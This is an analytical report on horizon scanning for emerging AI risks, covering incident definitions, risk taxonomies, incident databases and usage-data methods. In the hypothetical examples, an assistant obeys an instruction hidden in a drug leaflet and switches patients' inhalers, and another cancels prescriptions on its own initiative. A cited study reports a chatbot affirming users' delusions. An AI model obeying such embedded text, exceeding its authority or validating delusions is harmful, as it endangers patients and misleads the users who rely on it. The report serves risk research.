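# Emerging AI risks outside established taxonomies, and how horizon scanning finds them

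## What it means for an AI risk to fit no existing category

People who manage the risks of artificial intelligence work largely from lists. A developer has a list of harmful behaviours to test for before releasing a model, a regulator has a list of harms that companies must report, and the staff of an incident database have a list of categories for classifying incidents. Each list reflects what its compilers knew when they wrote it. A risk they did not have in mind can go untested and uncounted even while a few researchers are describing it in public. Researchers described prompt injection, emergent misalignment, multi-agent risk, gradual disempowerment and delusions linked to chatbots before these risks drew wide attention. Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of issues that are not yet widely recognised, is a way to find such risks.

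### Hazard, risk, incident and taxonomy

Suppose an online pharmacy's AI assistant sometimes gives the adult dose when a parent asks about a child. That flaw is a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm, whether or not it has. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. The same flaw therefore carries a small risk if the assistant discusses only cough sweets, and a large one if it discusses opioids and thousands of parents consult it every night. If a child swallows the wrong dose and falls ill, that is an incident.

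The OECD's formal wording is broader than the example. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm under one of four headings:

- (a) injury or harm to people's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that safeguard basic rights, workers' rights and intellectual property;
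- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the natural environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" the harm. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. The definitions also cover harms that arise when several AI systems interact and harms that occur during development, before broad deployment.

Sources differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. If a pharmacist notices the wrong dose at the counter and corrects it, Perset and Aranda classify the event as a hazard because nobody was harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, indexes "harms or near harms", according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). In this broader sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. This definition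 is more useful for finding new risks because a near miss exposes the same flaw as an accident.

A taxonomy is a structured list of risk categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. The OECD's is very small, with four headings, while the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from many published frameworks, is much larger. The rules matter as much as the headings, because a reader can't always tell from the headings alone where a harm belongs. Under the OECD's rules, for instance, damage to a person's reputation falls under violations of rights, while damage to a company's reputation falls under harm to property.

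### What people use a taxonomy to decide

The most obvious use of a risk taxonomy is in testing. If the pharmacy's supplier works from a list that includes dangerous medical advice, somebody will write questions about doses and check the assistant's answers before launch. If the list has no entry for customers who come to depend on the assistant, probably nobody will test for that, and the lack of findings will look like evidence that there is no problem.

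Taxonomies and reporting rules also determine what gets into the statistics. When Perset and colleagues designed a common form for reporting AI incidents, they collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. A criterion qualified if it appeared in at least three of the four resources, or if it supplied essential detail that the recurrent criteria lacked. This is a sensible way to reach agreement between countries, but it favours what existing systems already record. The way incidents are collected narrows the statistics further. As of March 2025, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor drew its cases from reputable news outlets selected by web traffic, and the OECD planned to accept outside submissions later. Until then, the monitor would omit any harm those outlets had not covered, even if it fully met the definition.

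The category a harm is placed in may well determine which agency handles it. Perset and Aranda place harm to an election under critical infrastructure in countries that class elections as infrastructure, and under harm to communities elsewhere. The OECD's explanatory article *Name it to tame it* argues for shared definitions because regulators in different countries need the same reference points to work together. Regulators still lack these reference points for the most serious cases. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting duties are emerging in law and policy, but that no operational criteria exist for when an incident should go beyond national handling to international coordination.

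### Four ways of not fitting

Whether a risk fits an existing category always depends on the starting list, which is the taxonomy a scan uses to judge whether a risk is new. It has little to do with how recent or serious the risk is. If the pharmacy assistant gave the wrong dose of a drug that came out last week, the error would still belong in a very old category. Engineers may also have discussed a problem for a decade before it appears on the list a regulator uses, if it appears there at all.

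Sometimes a taxonomy has no category for a risk. For example, one written when assistants could only answer questions will have no entry for an assistant that cancels a customer's repeat prescription on its own initiative. Of the ways a taxonomy can fail, this is the easiest to fix, because its compilers can add an entry once somebody has seen the problem occur.

Other risks fall partly into several categories. Under the OECD's rules, a faked audio message that gives voters the wrong polling date counts as disinformation, and therefore as a rights violation. It also counts as harm to either infrastructure or communities, depending on the country. This overlap causes problems only if nobody puts the parts together, because each office then sees a few minor cases in its own category and has no reason to think they belong to something larger.

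A risk can also fit a category in name even though the category implies the wrong cause or remedy. For example, a parent might stop calling the doctor about a sick child because an AI assistant is always so reassuring. Someone classifying the resulting harm would probably file it under inaccurate information, even though every answer was correct. The usual remedy for inaccuracy is to improve the answers, which would give the parent more reason to rely on them. This kind of misfit is hard to notice because the case already has a category.

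The last kind of misfit is harm that develops too gradually to have a date. Pharmacists who let the assistant check prescriptions for ten years may become worse at spotting its errors, even though each day's work looks fine. Perset and Aranda anticipated part of this problem. They note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and they chose the phrase "series of events" to allow for it. But the pharmacists' loss of skill can't be divided into separate incidents. The word "circumstance" in the definition perhaps covers it, but data collection is too narrow to capture it, because the people who collect the data look for occurrences. Perset and colleagues include the date of occurrence in their list of incident metadata, and a news-based monitor depends on something having happened that a journalist could write up.

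Many taxonomies end with an "other" category for whatever the named categories do not cover. This keeps odd cases on record, but a tester cannot write a test for "other". It also does not help with the reassured parent or the faked message, because a clerk who has found a plausible heading will not go on to consider "other".

### How scanning differs from forecasting and monitoring

Bengston, Mauno and Hujala (2024), in *Horizon Scanning*, describe the core of horizon scanning as searching varied sources for early signals of change, collecting them in a database and exploring what they might imply. In AI, a signal is a single observation that may point to a new risk, such as a case report, an odd test result or an argument. Signals that seem to belong together become a candidate risk, meaning a possible risk that someone has described but nobody has yet classified or ranked. Bengston and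 colleagues advise scanners to include fringe sources, because change often starts far from mainstream thinking. They also prefer simple templates for recording signals, because long ones burden scanners. Someone with a vague worry is unlikely to fill in an incident form with 29 criteria, which serves a different purpose.

Forecasting puts probabilities on stated questions. A forecaster could estimate the chance that a health authority will attribute a child's death to an AI assistant's advice before 2029, but only after somebody has thought to ask. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which has run and joined many scans, similarly says that forecasters use past and present data to predict how the future might turn out, whereas scanning is part of foresight, which explores a range of possible futures. CSER's scans do use some numbers, but usually only to estimate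 when an issue might emerge and how urgently researchers should look into it.

Monitoring tracks known issues. The pharmacy might count complaints about wrong doses every month, and a rise would be worth knowing about, but the count would never show that the parent had stopped ringing the doctor.

Horizon scanning takes two forms, a distinction often credited to Amanatidou and colleagues (2012), in *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*. In exploratory scanning, scanners try to pick up the full spectrum of signals that could affect a field, without choosing an issue beforehand. In issue-centred scanning, they start with an issue somebody has already identified and look for further signals that confirm or disconfirm that it is emerging. Bengston and colleagues note that a large project may use both, with a broad exploratory phase followed by an issue-centred one.

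Issue-centred scanning is close to monitoring, and some authors use the word "monitor" for it. But scanners are still unsure whether the issue is real, whereas staff who count wrong doses at the pharmacy already know that such errors happen. Issue-centred scanning is probably most needed for slow harms. One error missed by a tired pharmacist can't show whether skill has declined over ten years, so someone who suspects a decline has to keep looking for evidence of it.

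Scanning also stops earlier than foresight as a whole. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, describes it as supplying information about what may be coming, whereas foresight goes on to dialogue, strategy and preparing decisions. She reports that clients often confuse the two. Those who do may expect a scan to produce a plan.

### From weak signals to present practice

The idea of searching for faint early signs owes much to H. Igor Ansoff, a founder of strategic management. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), written after the Arab oil embargo, Ansoff pointed out that most of the firms caught unaware by the petroleum crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. The lack of such systems had been the usual explanation for the surprises that had overtaken large companies since the early 1950s.

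Ansoff's alternative was to attend to weak signals, the earliest signs of a change. The term comes from a radar metaphor, according to *Weak Signals for Strategic Intelligence*, a handbook for managers. The handbook contrasts radar with a rear-view mirror because techniques that extend the past forward may be unsuitable when the surroundings change fast and discontinuously. *Preparation not prediction* (2026), an article on Ansoff's legacy, also stresses his interest in an organisation's readiness to detect change and respond to it. His observation about the oil crisis is good evidence that forecasting systems were not enough. It is not evidence that firms that watched for weak signals would have done better, because that would require comparing them with firms that did not.

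Governments took up scanning as well. Since at least 2004, the British government has used a definition that includes matters at the margins of current thinking and planning. *Risks on the horizon* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, aimed to cover risks that may lie beyond the scope of ordinary risk assessment. The centre's staff imagined several changed worlds, asked what could go wrong in each, and identified 40 risks in ten clusters. Respondents to the study's survey rated three of the 40 as potentially existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and loss of power by humans.

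Conservation scientists did the most to make horizon scanning routine. In their 2009 paper *The need for environmental horizon scanning*, Sutherland and Woodroof argued that many issues that had surprised policymakers were foreseeable with hindsight, and that regular scans should become standard environmental practice. The argument is weak in its reliance on hindsight, because after the event the one relevant signal stands out from all the others that came to nothing. The proposal still caught on, and Sutherland and a changing group of colleagues have published annual scans of conservation issues for well over a decade. CSER researchers took part in some of these scans and went on to use related techniques to scan bioengineering, public health and biological security. Those techniques also influenced CSER's work on malicious uses of AI.

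The broadest survey of current horizon scanning is the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), which draws on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025. These range from the work of single government units to international initiatives, and their methods vary widely. Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, contributed to the review with *Scan of scans*, its own synthesis of 64 openly available technology scans from the same years. The OECD reports that early signals are difficult to interpret and calls for robust standards. Scanning is clearly common, but the number of exercises does not measure how often it works. The scans also cover technologies such as quantum computing and advanced materials, and were often meant to find opportunities as much as harms.

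Horizon scanners increasingly use AI in their work. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us* (2025) reports a survey in which between 60% and 69% of participants used AI for early research such as scanning and clustering signals. They rated it good at gathering and summarising but incapable of true judgement. Bengston and colleagues worried in early 2024 that AI depends on large amounts of historical data and lacks the creativity needed to spot weak signals. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the concern about creativity may be out of date. The dependence on past data matters more for risks outside existing taxonomies, because an AI tool that sorts reports by past labels will tend to put a strange case under a familiar heading.

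According to Bengston and colleagues, most scans go through scoping, collecting, analysing and communicating. Scanning for AI risks has more steps. The scanners choose a starting list of risks and look for gaps in it. They then gather signals from users, clinicians and incident records, and test models for behaviour that nobody predicted. They also question experts in structured rounds and consider what harms could occur that have not yet caused an incident. Next, they decide which candidates need a new category, rank them, and warn about those that merit it. Some years later they, or preferably somebody else, check what the scan missed and how often its warnings were right.

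## Choosing a starting list of risks and finding its gaps

Scanners have to choose a starting list of risks before they collect any material. The choice is easier once they have decided whose harm counts, over what period and above what severity.

### Setting the scope

Whether to count harm to AI systems themselves as a risk is contentious. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the 74 published documents they reviewed for the MIT AI Risk Repository covered the welfare of AI systems. They think it deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out that advanced systems are sentient. A scan can reasonably leave the question out as long as the scanners say so, because readers tend to assume that a risk left unmentioned is not a concern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international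 organisation based in Beijing, is a good model because it calls military AI an important part of the subject and states plainly that it does not examine it.

The choice of period can greatly change how a risk ranks. Respondents to the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked the adverse outcomes of AI 30th of 33 global risks over the next two years, and fifth over the next ten. A short period also leaves little time to act on a warning. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found federal measures that took up to 664 days from proposal to enactment, so legislators who hear of a risk a year ahead may still act too late.

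A severity threshold removes fewer risks from a scan than one might expect. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. The MIT repository uses the same 24 categories, so a scan limited to possible catastrophes could still keep three quarters of them. A threshold also forces scanners to estimate severity when they have the least evidence. When the first parent stopped ringing the doctor, for example, nobody could have known how many others would do the same. It is probably better to keep the threshold low while collecting signals and to assess severity later, when ranking them.

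Scanners should also record which edition of the starting list they used. In August 2024, FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* described an MIT repository with 23 subdomains. The current edition has 24, so a risk that seems new when checked against the first edition could already be in the latest.

### What the MIT repository contains

The MIT repository is a sensible default because it draws on so many other lists. It consists of a database and two taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that each database entry links a risk to its source document, with a quotation and page number, and that anyone can download the whole thing.

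The Causal Taxonomy covers how a risk comes about. It has three variables:

- entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk;
- intent: whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal;
- timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each variable also has an "other" code. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by hazard and harm into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

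Slattery and colleagues built both taxonomies using best-fit framework synthesis. They tried to code the collected risks with an existing taxonomy, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the result was stable. They started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI for causes, and from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues for harms.

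The March 2026 paper lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Each document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. An earlier preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), listed 1,612 risks from 65 documents in its 2025 edition. The average was also 8, and the most comprehensive document covered 19 subdomains (the preprint gives this as 70%, but 19 of 24 is 79%).

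Many risks in the database are coded "other". In the 2025 edition, 20% of risks have this code for entity, 31% for intent and 25% for timing. The 2026 figures are 21%, about 30% (by subtraction) and 25%, respectively. Slattery and colleagues also redefined "other" for entity, which had meant some other or ambiguous cause and now explicitly includes risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI.

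How neglected a topic looks depends on whether one counts entries or documents. In the preprint, competitive pressure between developers makes up 1% of the entries but appears in 21% of the documents. Toxic content makes up 8% of the entries and appears in 33% of the documents. Counting documents is the better measure of neglect, because the number of entries partly reflects how finely authors divide a subject. AI welfare is rare on both counts, with under 1% of entries and 3% of documents.

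The repository has some weaknesses as a measuring instrument. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way. The database does not record how likely or severe a risk is. The subdomain numbers are also unreliable, because the website reverses the papers' numbers for fraud and cyberattacks. Hung and colleagues swap the descriptions of these two subdomains in their appendix, so scanners should identify subdomains by name rather than number, and check the description too.

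### Filing one incident under several lists

Suppose a drug manufacturer hides an instruction in the text of a product leaflet. An online pharmacy's AI assistant, which can now change orders, reads the leaflet and moves 300 asthma patients to that manufacturer's inhaler. The pharmacist who has to approve the changes has approved the assistant's suggestions for two years without finding a fault, and she approves these too. One patient cannot work the new inhaler and ends up in hospital.

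Where this incident belongs depends on how the compilers of a list organised it. Besides the MIT taxonomies and the OECD's four headings, a scanner might use any of the following:

- The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks.
- Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, have 13 categories for harm on the scale of a society, from environmental harm to loss of control.
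- The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of software security specialists, publishes a top ten of weaknesses in applications that use language models, most recently revised for 2025.
- The EU has a list of systemic risks that developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to assess.

| List | Organised by | Where the inhaler incident goes |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, Causal Taxonomy | Cause | After deployment; entity and intent are disputable |
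| Slattery and colleagues, Domain Taxonomy | Hazard and harm | Security vulnerabilities and attacks, or fraud, or overreliance |
| OECD | Harm | Injury to health |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Cause and scale | Misuse or malfunctions |
| Uuk and colleagues | Harm to society | Nowhere, unless many pharmacies use the same assistant |
| OWASP, 2025 edition | Technical weakness and method of attack | Prompt injection and excessive agency |
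| EU list of systemic risks | Legal duty | Probably nowhere, because the harm is too small |

The Causal Taxonomy is harder to apply than it looks. A human wrote the hidden instruction, an AI system changed the orders and another human approved them, so the best code for entity is probably "other". The manufacturer expected to sell more inhalers but did not expect anyone to go to hospital, so two careful coders could disagree about intent without either making a mistake.

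The three groups in the International AI Safety Report overlap for a different reason. Misuse and malfunction describe causes, while "systemic" describes how far the effects reach. The manufacturer's trick is misuse, the assistant following instructions in a leaflet is a malfunction, and the problem is arguably systemic if pharmacists everywhere have stopped checking.

OWASP's list is the most useful one for an engineer, who would stop the assistant from treating leaflets as instructions and limit the orders it can change. But the pharmacist would still approve whatever the assistant suggested. OWASP's 2023 edition had a separate entry for overreliance. The 2025 edition covers it under misinformation, which fits this case poorly because the assistant told the pharmacist nothing false. The MIT repository has a subdomain for overreliance, but Slattery and colleagues put each risk only in the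 most relevant subdomain, and most coders would choose security for this one.

Her habit may well cause the next incident, so it should stay in the record. A scanner can keep it there by noting a second category beside the main one, and by checking the case against another list that is organised differently. A list of attacks works well with a list of harms, since two lists of harms will often have the same gaps.

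How finely a list divides its subject also matters. The World Economic Forum's list of 33 risks has a single entry for AI, which covers the inhaler incident, the reassured parent, the faked polling date and any AI risk discovered in the future. A scan that started from this list would never find a new AI risk, because every one would fit the existing entry.

The coarse entry also makes the Forum's result hard to interpret. AI's rise from 30th place to fifth could reflect fear of unemployment, of losing control of AI systems, or of thousands of small failures like the pharmacy's. One of these worries could grow while another faded, without changing the rank. The entry also leaves out some AI risks, because the Forum lists misinformation and cyber insecurity separately. OWASP's list, by contrast, covers one field in detail, so nearly every social harm would look new against it.

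### Searching 192 cells for gaps

A scanner can look for gaps systematically by combining the two MIT taxonomies. Two entities, two intents and two timings give eight combinations, which makes 192 cells across the 24 subdomains. The scanner filters the database for each cell and reads the matching entries.

Some cells are easy to imagine. For example, a company could design a companion app to make its users dependent, which would be overreliance that people cause intentionally after deployment. Other cells hardly make sense, such as environmental harm that an AI system causes intentionally before deployment.

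Suppose the filter returns nothing for privacy harms that an AI system causes intentionally before deployment. The scanners should ask whether a model still in training could set out to obtain private data that nobody meant to give it. They would then ask the people who run the training what such a model can access, and check test results for anything similar. If it seems possible, they have a candidate risk. If models in training have no access to such data, the scanners record that reason and the date, because the access may change.

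An empty cell on its own is weak evidence of a gap, partly because most cells would contain few risks anyway. Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 risks by cause. If the "other" codes were independent across the three causal variables, about 610 risks would have a definite code for all three (1,480 × 0.79 × 0.70 × 0.75), or roughly three per cell. But only 13% of the risks arise before deployment, so the 96 pre-deployment cells would share about 106 entries. At an average of 1.1 per cell, chance alone would leave about a third of them empty, even if authors had given every subdomain equal attention. The estimate is rough because an entry that doesn't specify intent probably doesn't specify timing either.

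Some cells are also empty because of the coding rules. Each risk goes into only one subdomain, so an entry about AI-generated disinformation may count under misuse and leave the neighbouring misinformation cell empty. The scanner should search related subdomains, and search the text of the entries for key words, before concluding that nobody has written about a risk.

The 192 cells also leave out every risk with an "other" code. Including those codes would give 27 combinations and 648 cells, far too many for 1,480 risks to fill. Reading the "other" entries separately is more practical. They are worth reading because they are likely to include harms that come from the way people and AI systems affect each other. One example is the parent who stopped ringing the doctor, since neither she nor the assistant caused the harm alone.

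### Comparing research with governance

The gap search shows which risks researchers have neglected. Governments neglect different ones, and comparing the two helps to sort the gaps. Hung and colleagues used the MIT subdomains to classify 684 US federal documents on AI, proposed and enacted, with activity between January 2020 and January 2026. They counted how many documents mentioned each risk and how many gave it "good coverage", which means explicit measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph long. The table compares their counts with the share of published frameworks that cover the same risk in Slattery and colleagues' preprint.

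| Subdomain | Share of 65 frameworks | Federal documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 35% | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 38 (6%) | 2 |
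| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% | 332 (49%) | 73 |

Researchers and officials both neglect AI welfare and multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. Concentration of power, by contrast, appears in about as many frameworks as security does, but federal documents mention security nearly sixteen times as often. Researchers have said for years that AI might concentrate power, so a horizon scan would add little by repeating it, but could help by looking for specific ways this might happen that no framework describes.

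The same five subdomains came last when the MIT AI Risk Initiative rated a larger collection of about 1,000 governance documents. Both analyses draw on the same archive, whose documents come mostly from the United States, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The initiative says a systematic validation of its method is still under way.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the documents, after being compared with rival companies' models and expert reviewers on six documents. The Initiative found that the model sometimes rated a document as covering a risk merely because it contained language about governance. That error would raise the counts, so the low figures are probably more reliable than the high ones.

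Thin coverage does not prove weak governance, as Hung and colleagues note. The archive generally leaves out laws that apply to everyone, such as a limit on power station emissions, which affects data centres whether or not its drafters had AI in mind. It is harder to think of an existing law that would similarly affect interacting AI agents. Hung and colleagues observe that the gaps tend to occur where harm is indirect, cumulative, or technically or politically complex, or where nobody is clearly responsible. Slow harms that cannot be tied to a particular date often have all of these features, so a scanner should expect official lists to omit them.

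### Why a list can look complete

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, warned that a list of risks can look complete when it is not. The MIT figures support them. Even the fullest framework in the 2026 paper leaves out four of the 24 subdomains, and the average framework leaves out 16. Someone who worked through an average framework would have no indication that two thirds were missing. When the repository first came out, Peter Slattery warned of "collective blind spots", FM magazine reported.

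The repository can give the same false assurance. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use its 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, to make sure they consider risks comprehensively. But the team revised the taxonomy until it could accommodate all the relevant risks they had collected, so its fit with those risks is not evidence that it covers others. A scanner can use the checklist to find risks missing from a particular framework, but needs evidence from outside the repository to find risks missing from every framework in it.

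A list compiled from published lists also repeats their omissions. Slattery and colleagues excluded commentaries, theses, book chapters, documents in languages other than English, and documents about a single sector or location. These exclusions are a reasonable way to keep a review manageable, but they would leave out a risk that Brazilian nurses had noticed and described in Portuguese.

Their search used software that learns from the papers a reviewer has already accepted and puts similar ones first. This let the team stop after screening 7,945 of 17,288 records. One of four papers they already knew were essential was ranked several thousand records further down. The team attributed this to a bug, switched to another model and found the paper almost at once. They noticed the problem only because they knew the paper existed, and would have missed an unfamiliar paper in the same position.

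Frameworks can also enter the repository long after they are published. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine frameworks added in December 2025, five of which dated from 2024 or earlier. The oldest, a British government discussion paper from 2023, came out before the team's original search in April 2024. The team reviews new suggestions twice a year, which accounts for some of the delay.

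For horizon scanning, the most important exclusion is of documents that cover only one category of risk. The rule suits Slattery and colleagues, who wanted broad classifications, but a new risk often first appears in a paper about that risk alone. It can enter the repository only after someone includes it in a broader framework and the MIT team finds, accepts and codes that framework. Scanners who want to learn of it sooner have to go to the people who first notice that something is wrong.

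## Collecting early reports from users, clinicians and incident records

Users, their relatives, or the doctors and colleagues around them are usually the first to notice a new problem. Even companies with good automated monitoring depend on their reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Companies want to find such failures, so the share is probably higher for harms that nobody set out to detect.

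Such observations reach horizon scanners through incident databases, clinical case reports, user forums and developers' usage data. For each channel, it helps to know how reports enter it, who codes them (assigns them to categories by written rules), how late they arrive and which never arrive.

### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a published source, such as a news story or a court filing. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to file the source as a report first, then attach it to an existing incident or write a new incident record. A new record needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

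These are good rules for an archive, but they keep out many early signals. Editors normally reject forecasts, criticism of a product without identified harm, and aggregate claims that they cannot break down into specific events. They count a chatbot's false answer as an incident only if it had consequences, such as someone relying on it or suffering psychological injury. They count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A bank employee stopping a transfer to a voice-cloning fraudster qualifies, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually does not. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

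The database keeps some of the rejected material as "issues", meaning harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. Anyone scanning for new risks should read these as well as the incidents.

The database hosts several taxonomies, but coding is incomplete. When Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed two of them in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, researchers had applied one to 214 of more than 750 incidents and the other to 188. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues still found no taxonomy that covered the whole database. Coders also disagree. Paeth and colleagues could reduce the disagreement by revising definitions and examples but could not remove it, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experience to the same case. Searching the text of the records is therefore safer than relying on the category counts.

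Reports can arrive years late. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 109 incidents that the database added between February and April 2026. One is a 2022 sinus operation in which a navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance. Several are deepfake advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria in 2023 and 2024, which Atherton found by searching Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. Editors date an incident by when it happened, so a chart of incidents by date tends to show too few in recent months, whatever the real trend. A scanner looking for newly added reports can sort by incident number instead.

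Slow harms are also hard to date and count. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It is unclear when officials introduced the faulty components, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. It is also unclear whether the scandal is one incident or thousands.

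### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that involves hardly any people. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 of these events concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a summary and record the type of harm and its severity. The OECD says the monitor finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

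The monitor processes events that are one to four days old, so it is much faster than the AI Incident Database. But an event's age is counted from when the story breaks. If families discuss a problem for a year before a journalist contacts one of them, the problem is already a year old when the monitor picks it up. The OECD also warns that articles published after the four days are likely to become separate events, so a long investigation into an old case may look like a second case.

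News coverage is also a poor measure of how common a harm is. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share over time. If the share for child safety grows, that could mean that more children are being harmed, or that one lawsuit has drawn editors' attention to the subject.

### Clinicians and user forums

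A clinical case report begins when a doctor finds a patient's illness unusual enough to write up. The doctor can see details that journalists normally don't, including the patient's medication, medical history and sometimes chat logs. Publication takes months at best. The doctor describes the case in diagnostic terms, so a horizon scanner who searches for an AI risk category may not find it. Case reports also miss people who never see a doctor and patients whose doctors never ask about chatbots.

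Forums are the fastest channel, since a post can appear within minutes of the event. Nobody classifies the posts, and usually nobody can verify them. Their writers rarely use the vocabulary of a taxonomy. A worried wife will write that her husband has been "up all night talking to the thing again", not that he shows overreliance, so a scanner should search for phrases like hers. Posts also come disproportionately from people who know that something is wrong, and the person posting is often a relative because the user feels fine.

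### Developers' usage data

Developers hold the largest record of what people do with chatbots, but its size and users' privacy prevent staff from simply reading it. Anthropic's early answer to this problem was Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details. Analysts browse the groups without opening the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own.

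This method suits exploratory scanning well because nobody has to decide beforehand what the groups will be. To protect privacy, however, Clio drops groups with too few users. This is a serious drawback for early warning, because the first ten people with a new problem would be too few.

Later work has mostly counted what researchers had already named. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations by purpose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude agreed with users' claims that they were being persecuted or had a grand destiny.

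Users rated conversations with more potential for harm more favourably than others. A developer that relies on ratings would count some of the harm as success, and users who are pleased with a conversation do not file complaints. Usage data can reveal such cases, but not what the person did afterwards. Outsiders learn of the results only when the company publishes them.

### Building categories from 499 incidents

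For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 generative AI incidents from public reports alone. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and removed by hand every case in which generative AI was not at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is curated automatically and uses a broader definition of an incident.

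For each incident, the researchers recorded the type of output (text, image, audio or video), up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Their initial list of harms merged two published taxonomies, and their initial list of failures came from an earlier study of engineering faults, with the MIT Causal Taxonomy as an aid to brainstorming. Two of the researchers practised on a random 10% of the incidents, revising the lists as they went. They then coded the rest independently and met regularly to settle every disagreement.

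When a report did not say whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed that it had. In one case a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong. This keeps ambiguous reports in the data, but the totals therefore include cases where harm was not confirmed.

The result was 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 kinds of failure in four groups. Only one harm was new. Li and colleagues call it "overburdening ecosystems", which occurs when generated material overwhelms a place meant for human work. For example, several magazines received so many poor machine-written stories that they closed their online submissions.

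Finding one new harm among 41 is weak evidence that the existing lists were nearly complete, because the coders began with those lists and the databases had already excluded anything that was not an event. The list of failures changed much more. Li and colleagues had to add categories such as undisclosed use, because the earlier study had covered only engineering faults and many of the incidents came from how people used the systems. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents (40%) and hallucination, where a system presents false claims as fact, to 56 (11%).

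Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Li and colleagues contrast this with an analysis of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues, which found that AI mostly harmed its users, and they attribute the difference to generative AI. They may be right, but Velázquez and colleagues covered all kinds of AI and used language models to classify the incidents, so the two studies differ in method as well as subject.

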